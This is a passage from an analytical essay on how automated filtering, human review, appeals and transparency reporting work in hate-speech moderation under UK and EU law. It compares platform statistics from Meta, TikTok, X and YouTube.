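The comparison depends on how a filter treats people who have done nothing wrong. Normally, someone who wants to suppress a statement has to show that it is unlawful, and the author can respond before a court decides. If a filter removes the post first, the author has to show that it was lawful, usually without knowing why it was removed. Even a filter that made no mistakes would have to examine everyone's posts to find the few that break the law.

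One reply is that nobody has to ask permission to publish, because platforms usually scan posts as they appear or soon afterwards, and authors can appeal removals. This difference matters if a post stays up for a day and people read it. It matters much less if software removes the post within seconds, because the author has then reached almost nobody. A right of appeal helps, but a comment about this evening's protest is worth little if the platform restores it next week.

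Victims can reply more strongly that reports come too late for them. A threat has already frightened its target by the time she reports it, and the threats in Delfi's case stayed up for six weeks. However, software can find a post early without removing it automatically. Suppose a threat gets 100 views an hour, someone reports it after an hour, and the platform takes another 24 hours to remove it. The threat will get about 2,500 views. If software sends it to a reviewer as soon as it appears, and the reviewer removes it within an hour, it will get about 100. Automatic removal would prevent those 100 too, but early detection and a quick human decision already prevent 96% of the views.

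This arrangement answers part of Llansó's objection. A person decides before the post is removed, so the author does not have to get an automated decision reversed. But the platform still examines everyone's posts, and it usually decides without hearing from the author first. The arrangement also requires enough reviewers to act within an hour. A law that required platforms to search for posts but not to have enough reviewers would push them back towards automatic removal.

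Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar, challenges the idea that each post should get something like a trial. In *Governing Online Speech* (2021), she argues that any system handling so many posts will make mistakes, so a platform or legislator has to choose which kind of mistake to prefer and how many to accept. Leaving a post up while it waits for a hearing is also a choice of this kind, and it harms the people the post attacks. A platform might reasonably accept more wrongful removals during an outbreak of violence than in an ordinary week.

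Douek is right that nobody can avoid this choice, and the calculations used to decide which posts go to reviewers follow the same logic. But weighing errors by their probability requires knowing how likely they are, and Meta does not publish the precision of its hate-speech detection, let alone its precision for each language or dialect. The case for compulsory filtering would be stronger if the law first required platforms to measure and publish their error rates.

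The prior-restraint argument applies mainly to governments. In the United States, the First Amendment prevents the state from requiring platforms to remove most hate speech, because most of it is lawful there. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability both for users' posts and for removing posts in good faith. A company may therefore filter everything or wait for reports, and Meta needed no change in the law to move from filtering towards waiting for reports in January 2025.

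### What Britain asks platforms to search for

The United Kingdom has left the EU, so the EU's ban on general monitoring no longer binds it, though the European Convention on Human Rights still does. Its Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering the most serious illegal content, which includes stirring up racial or religious hatred. In a policy paper, the UK government interprets this as a duty to "proactively identify and remove" such content.

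Ofcom, the communications regulator, writes codes of practice for meeting the duty. A platform that follows the codes counts as complying with the Act, but platforms may meet their duties in other ways. Ofcom can recommend proactive technology in the codes. The Act's definition of this technology includes software that analyses posts for illegal content, except when the platform uses it in response to a report. Ofcom must consider how accurate, effective and free of bias the technology is. It can recommend the technology only for content that people communicate publicly, according to Ofcom's *Volume 3 transparency trust and other guidance*.

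In June 2025 Ofcom proposed that some services assess whether accurate and effective tools existed to detect several harms, and use any that did. The list in techUK's *Ofcom sets out additional safety measures under the OSA regime* (2025) includes new child sexual abuse material, content promoting suicide or self-harm, and fraud, but not hate offences. Ofcom set no percentage for accuracy in the draft, but asked for an appropriate balance between precision and recall, and for people to review an appropriate proportion of what the software found.

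How much human review is "appropriate" could vary greatly with the type of harm. If 99% of matches with a list of known images are correct, checking a small sample may be enough. If a classifier's flags are mostly wrong, as they were for hateful tweets, a platform would have to review nearly all of them before removing anything.

Ofcom announced its decisions on 16 November 2026. *Online Safety* (2025), Ofcom's updated consultation page, states that certain services should use hash matching to detect known images of child sexual abuse and terrorist content, and software that can detect new images of such abuse. None of the measures it lists is aimed at hate offences, though they may still cover some hateful material, such as copies of a terrorist's video of a racist attack.

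Ian Murray, the online safety minister, said more platforms would now have to search for abuse material and terrorist content, "not wait for it to be reported" (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material*, 2026). He laid a separate code on proactive technologies before Parliament the same day (Murray, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, 2026). The new duties should take effect in early 2027 if Parliament approves them.

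Most of Ofcom's choices so far involve finding copies of known images. *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026), for example, recommends hash matching for intimate images shared without consent. To detect new child abuse images, software has to judge material that nobody has seen before. But an image of child abuse is illegal whoever posts it and whatever the caption says, whereas the same slur can be used to attack someone or to complain about an attack.

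Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on proactive technology for "a broader range of harms", which it has not named but which could include hate speech. It is also considering telling certain services to use specific technologies, rather than asking them to assess what is available, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*. Ofcom already has a separate power to order a company to use a particular technology, but only for terrorism and child sexual exploitation and abuse, according to its *Annual Report on Notices to deal with terrorism content and/or CSEA content* (2025).

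For now, Ofcom's most specific arrangement on hate speech depends on user reports. In May 2026, X promised to review suspected illegal hate and terrorist content within an average of 24 hours after British users report it through a dedicated tool (Ofcom, 2026). The average is measured over three months, and X also promised to review at least 85% of these reports within a fixed maximum time. X had submitted its first quarterly report by mid-October, according to Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026).

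An average allows some long delays. If X reviewed 95% of reports in two hours and the other 5% in 18 days, the average would still be just under 24 hours, and X would probably meet the 85% target too. Neither target measures whether X's decisions are correct or covers hateful posts that nobody reports.

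## The EU's Digital Services Act: reasons, human review of appeals and outside review

Besides banning general monitoring obligations, the Digital Services Act regulates how people report a post, what the platform must tell the post's author about its decision, and who can review that decision. Its duties have applied to the largest platforms since August 2023.

### A removed post and a rejected report

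Suppose the woman who quoted a slur she heard on a bus lives in Bratislava and wrote her post in Slovak, and another user reports it as illegal hate speech. Article 16 of the Act requires the platform to offer an easy way to send such a notice, which should give the post's exact location and explain why the post is illegal. The platform must tell the user who reported the post what it decided and whether it used software to decide. The Act requires the platform to act in a timely and careful way but, unlike NetzDG, sets no deadline in hours or days.

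If the platform removes the post, Article 17 entitles the author to a statement of reasons. The statement must name the law or platform rule she broke, and disclose whether the platform acted on a notice, whether software found the post and whether software made the decision. The same duty applies if the platform demotes a post or suspends an account.

The Act requires human review only if the post's author complains. Until then, a classifier may find the post, remove it and fill in the statement of reasons, as long as the statement discloses the automation. Article 20 gives the author six months to complain free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint solely by automated means. "Appropriately qualified staff" must supervise the decision.

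Someone whose report of an attack is rejected has the same right to complain, so the procedure can correct wrongful removals as well as missed attacks that someone reported, but not those that nobody reported.

If the complaint fails, either person can take the dispute to a certified outside body under Article 21, or go to court. The outside body charges users little or nothing, but its decision does not bind the platform. Article 22 creates trusted flaggers, organisations with proven expertise whose notices platforms must handle first, though the platform still decides what to do with them. Article 15 requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated tools are and how often they may be wrong.

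### What supervision by qualified staff requires

The Act does not specify what the staff must do. On a lenient reading, they could oversee the software that decides complaints and check a sample of its decisions. That reading is hard to reconcile with the ban on purely automated decisions, because software alone would decide every complaint outside the sample.

In February 2026, the largest platforms published their first reports in the EU's standard format, covering July to December 2025. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a study by the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati in Denmark's digital ministry, compares the reports. The figures below are for the whole EU and cover all the platforms' rules, not only those on hate speech.

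| Platform | Complaints a month | Complaints that led to a full or partial reversal | Median time to handle a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 2,512,718 | 46% | 1.9 hours |
| Instagram | 1,413,398 | 40% | 0.2 hours |
| Facebook | 1,082,032 | 30% | 1.1 hours |
| X | 105,156 | 6% | 104 hours |
| YouTube | 66,675 | 27% | 4 hours |

X's 6% reversal rate is misleading because about three-quarters of the complaints it received never reached a decision. Among those that did, X reversed its original moderation decision in roughly a quarter, a rate similar to YouTube's.

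Instagram handled half of its complaints within about 12 minutes. That speed is a good reason for a regulator to ask how Meta's staff are involved, but it doesn't prove that Meta breaks the rule on human review, because the reports don't show whether people or algorithms examined the complaints.

Real review is possible despite the number of complaints. Facebook and Instagram together received about 2.5 million a month. At 30 seconds each, reading them all would take about 21,000 hours a month, the work of roughly 140 full-time people. At two minutes each, it would take about 550 people, far fewer than the 2,961 Spanish-speaking moderators Meta lists.

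For supervision to be real, the reviewer must have enough time, understand the language, see the whole post and the author's explanation, and have the authority to reverse the decision. She should also judge the post before seeing the software's recommendation, because people readily adopted a model's suggestions in the experiments on automation bias. A regulator could test this by having a platform put complaints with known answers into the queue. If reviewers corrected 90% of wrongful removals when they judged alone, but only 50% when they could see the recommendation, the platform's choice to show it would leave another four in ten wrongful removals uncorrected, even though a person was formally involved in every case.

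### Moderators by language

Platforms must also report how many moderators have at least upper-intermediate skills in each official EU language. Facebook and Instagram, which share their moderators, cover 23 of the 24 languages. YouTube also covers 23, TikTok 22 and X nine.

Platforms have very few moderators for some languages. Meta lists 1,923 for Portuguese but three for Estonian, two for Latvian and one for Maltese. Some of its Spanish and Portuguese speakers presumably also review posts from Latin America. For Danish, Meta has 25 moderators, YouTube has 24 and X has none, while TikTok has cut its number from 27 to 11 since 2023. Some platforms count a moderator once for each language they speak, and few disclose whether their moderators work full time, so real capacity may be smaller than these figures.

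In a monitoring exercise in late 2025, INACH's members reported posts in Maltese to the large platforms as hate speech and added translations to help the reviewers. The platforms removed none of the posts.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

TikTok reversed its decision in 46% of the complaints it received in the EU, but this is not its error rate across all decisions, because it counts only those that drew a complaint. Worldwide, TikTok removed 204.5 million videos between July and September 2025 and later reinstated 8.95 million, or 4.4%, according to Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*. TikTok gave a similar figure, under 5%, for the following three months.

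As with YouTube's appeals in 2020, people with a good case are more likely to complain, so the 46% is probably far above TikTok's error rate. The 4.4% may be too low, since it leaves out mistakes that nobody challenged.

TikTok (2025) also claimed 99.1% accuracy for its automated moderation in the second half of 2024, and TikTok's *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report* puts accuracy in the EU at 99.2% for the first half of 2025. An error rate of 0.8% is hard to reconcile with a worldwide reinstatement rate more than five times as high, unless TikTok is much more accurate in the EU or counts only some of the reversed removals as errors. None of these figures is specific to hate speech, where errors are likely to be more common.

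### Records that do not add up

Platforms submit their statements of reasons to the Transparency Database, which has separate fields for how content was detected and how the decision was made. Anyone could in principle use these fields to calculate how often software finds hate speech and how often it also decides what to do about it, but the accuracy of the result depends on how carefully each platform fills in the form.

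Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, analysed 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted during the database's first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. A considerable part of the data was inconsistent, and X's data had the most inconsistencies.

The European Commission's *Statement of reason details* shows a contradictory record of a decision about a text posted in May 2026, in the category of illegal or harmful speech. According to the explanation, the platform detected the violation because of a report, but the field for the source of the information lists the platform's "own voluntary initiative". The platform may have used the other options only for formal legal notices, and not for ordinary reports under its own rules. If platforms do this often, a count of decisions made on their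 own initiative will include many removals prompted by reports and make their software look better at finding hate speech than it is.

In the standard reports, Facebook put 70% of the decisions it took on its own initiative into a category called "other", and Instagram put 49% there, so the reports do not show what share of Meta's action against hate speech was automatic. The Danish centre found about 240 million such unexplained decisions across eight platforms in six months.

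### Appeals Centre Europe

Outside bodies see far fewer cases, but they publish what they decided. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified dispute bodies, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It checks whether the platform applied its own rules correctly, with reference to human rights, and does not decide whether a post is illegal. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026.

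The centre made nearly 10,300 decisions that year, and users won 88% of them. In 7,378 cases, mostly about suspended accounts, the centre decided in the user's favour by default because the platform did not send the content in question. These cases make up most of the users' wins, and they don't show whether the platform's moderation decisions were right. In the 2,907 cases where the centre could examine the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

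Default decisions are less common when the user wants a post taken down, because the centre can often view the post online. Once a platform has removed a post, only the platform can supply it. The centre decided about two-thirds of disputes over removed posts by default, compared with about a third of disputes over posts that stayed up. It does not publish separate default figures for hate speech.

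On the merits, it reviewed 1,433 posts that users had reported as hate speech and the platforms had left up.

| Platform | Disputes reviewed | Centre disagreed with the platform | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 291 | 242 | 83% |
| Instagram | 565 | 418 | 74% |
| Facebook | 385 | 235 | 61% |
| YouTube | 192 | 111 | 58% |
| All four | 1,433 | 1,006 | 70% |

It reviewed 77 posts that platforms had removed as hate speech and disagreed with 35 of the removals (45%). With so few cases, chance alone could have moved that figure by about 11 percentage points either way.

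The 70% is a share of the disputes the centre reviewed over posts left up, not of all the hate-speech reports that platforms rejected. More than 1,000 of those disputes came from three organisations that specialise in hate speech, which had good reason to pick strong cases. Suppose a platform rejects 100,000 reports and is wrong about 5,000 of them. If such organisations dispute 700 of the wrong rejections and 300 of the correct ones, the centre will disagree with the platform in 70% of the disputes, although only 5% of all the rejections were wrong.

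The figures are better evidence of clear moderation failures that a report did not correct. In March 2026, Vigilia Tech, a non-profit, submitted hundreds of disputes about racist abuse on Instagram around a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. Many of the comments compared Black players to monkeys, which Meta's rules explicitly forbid. The centre had reviewed 20 of these disputes by the time it published its report, and it disagreed with Meta in all of them.

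Winning a dispute often has no effect. The centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three organisations' disputes and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. Decisions take 65 days on average, so even a platform that complies will usually act long after most people have seen the post. YouTube also maintains that comments fall outside the Act.

### How platforms respond to notices

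Facebook received about 128,600 notices of illegal content a month in the EU in the second half of 2025, and took nine moderation actions for every 100 reported items. Instagram took 19, YouTube 53 and X 64. These differences may reflect what people report as much as how carefully each platform checks. Most notices to YouTube, for example, are about copyright. Software handles 57% of all YouTube's notices, while Facebook and Instagram report that people handle all of theirs.

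X received about 10,100 notices about hate speech each month, and TikTok received about 9,200. Meta can't give such a figure, because its form for illegal content has no category for hate speech. Users have to choose "other" and name the law themselves.

The EU has approved 83 trusted flaggers, but so far they have sent the eight platforms only 795 notices a month, compared with over 400,000 from ordinary users. For every 100 items that trusted flaggers reported, Facebook took three actions and TikTok took 62. Many of the notices to Facebook were about scams, so its low figure is weak evidence of how it treats expert reports of hate speech.

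Tests by outside organisations can look quite different from the platforms' own figures. Facebook reports a median of 15 hours to act on a notice. When digiQ, a Slovak association that monitors hate speech, used the same legal procedure in 2025, the median was 41 days, according to INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*. TikTok assessed digiQ's notices in half an hour but left nearly 80% of the posts online, including incitement to violence. A quick answer can thus be a quick rejection. When digiQ used special channels for expert organisations instead, platforms removed over 85% of the illegal content. (digiQ also brought many of the disputes that Appeals Centre Europe decided, so its findings and the centre's are not fully independent.)

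### The revised code of conduct

The EU also measures responses to hate-speech notices through a code of conduct. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to the first version in 2016. Lacourt (2025) explains in *Revised code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* that the revised version became part of the Act's framework on 20 January 2025 and covers whatever counts as illegal hate speech under national law.

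Platforms that sign the code promise to review within 24 hours at least half of the notices they get from approved monitoring organisations. The organisations test this over up to six weeks. Michalon (2025), in *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*, writes that the organisations at first only collected data for the Commission but have become openly critical of the exercise over the years.

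In the first test of the revised code, in November and December 2025, the platforms reviewed 57.7% of notices within 24 hours. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) warns that the method has changed too much for comparison with earlier rounds, so the apparent fall in the removal rate since 2022, to 60.6%, may not be real. All the platforms tested except X disputed a significant share of the notices or classed them as errors, often because the organisations that sent them had used the wrong reporting channel.

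INACH's own results from the exercise, which do not include every organisation, show large differences between platforms and reporting channels that do not appear in the averages. When its members reported posts as ordinary users, Facebook removed 60%, Instagram 39% and YouTube 27%. Reports through Meta's special partner channels led to removal less often, at 35% on Facebook and 17% on Instagram. digiQ found the opposite, perhaps because the organisations sent different kinds of posts through each channel. YouTube gave no sign of having assessed 74% of ordinary reports, although it may have reviewed some of them without replying.

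It is not always clear whether a post counts as "removed". X often blocked a post in one country and left it visible elsewhere, and some organisations could not tell whether a post had been taken down or only hidden from them. Results also vary by country. In Spain, TikTok removed 69% of the hate speech reported to it and X removed 15%, according to a bulletin from the government's Observatorio Español del Racismo y la Xenofobia (2025).

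TikTok's first report under the revised code is more favourable. As quoted by Social Media Today, it says that TikTok reviewed 88.7% of content flagged by users within 24 hours and removed 96.3% of the content that broke its rules before any user reported it. TikTok also counted 56,549 user reports of illegal hate speech in the second half of 2025, covering about 30,128 separate items, and took a median of 3.05 hours to act on them.

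The 88.7% probably describes notices from monitoring organisations rather than ordinary users. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026) gives the same figure for notices that these organisations sent through designated channels during the six-week test, and 90.1% for notices sent through ordinary channels. The test covered only 362 notices to TikTok, of which 241 were valid. TikTok removed 83.8% of the content reported through designated channels and 67.7% of the content reported through ordinary ones.

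Appeals Centre Europe reviewed TikTok decisions to leave reported posts up and disagreed with 83% of them. This does not conflict with the 96.3% proactive rate, which covers only posts that were removed.

### Enforcement and the charge of censorship

In October 2025, the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram made it too hard to report illegal content and used misleading design in the reporting process. It also objected that their appeal systems did not seem to let users explain why they disagreed or provide evidence. This second objection is central to Article 20 in hate-speech cases. The woman in Bratislava could explain in one sentence that she was quoting a stranger, but if the appeal form has no room for it, the reviewer has little more information than the classifier had. Meta can contest the preliminary finding before the Commission makes its decision.

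Critics of the Act worry instead that it pushes platforms to remove too much. The US House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), a report by the committee's Republicans, presents the hate-speech code as an early step in a European censorship campaign. It cites meetings in which senior Commission officials told platforms that the EU's voluntary codes were meant to "fill [the] regulatory gap" until binding law arrived. The Commission usually replies that the Act does not define what is illegal and does not require platforms to remove lawful posts.

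The reply is correct about the text of the Act, but it does not show how platforms respond to the law. A platform can become liable if it receives a notice about a clearly illegal post and leaves the post up, which gives it a reason to remove doubtful posts too. But removing a post can now oblige the platform to handle a complaint from the person who posted it and to pay for an outside dispute, neither of which NetzDG required in its early years. Facebook's nine actions per 100 reported items do not suggest that it removes whatever people report, though some of the items it acted on may have been lawful.

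The critics have a stronger case about the code of conduct. The code is voluntary, and its signatories mainly promise to review notices, not to remove posts. But independent auditors check every year whether the largest signatories keep their commitments, and the Commission uses the code as a benchmark when judging their compliance with the Act. The published results also include the share of reported content that each platform removed. A platform that rejects many mistaken notices will look worse on that measure than one that removes everything reported to it.
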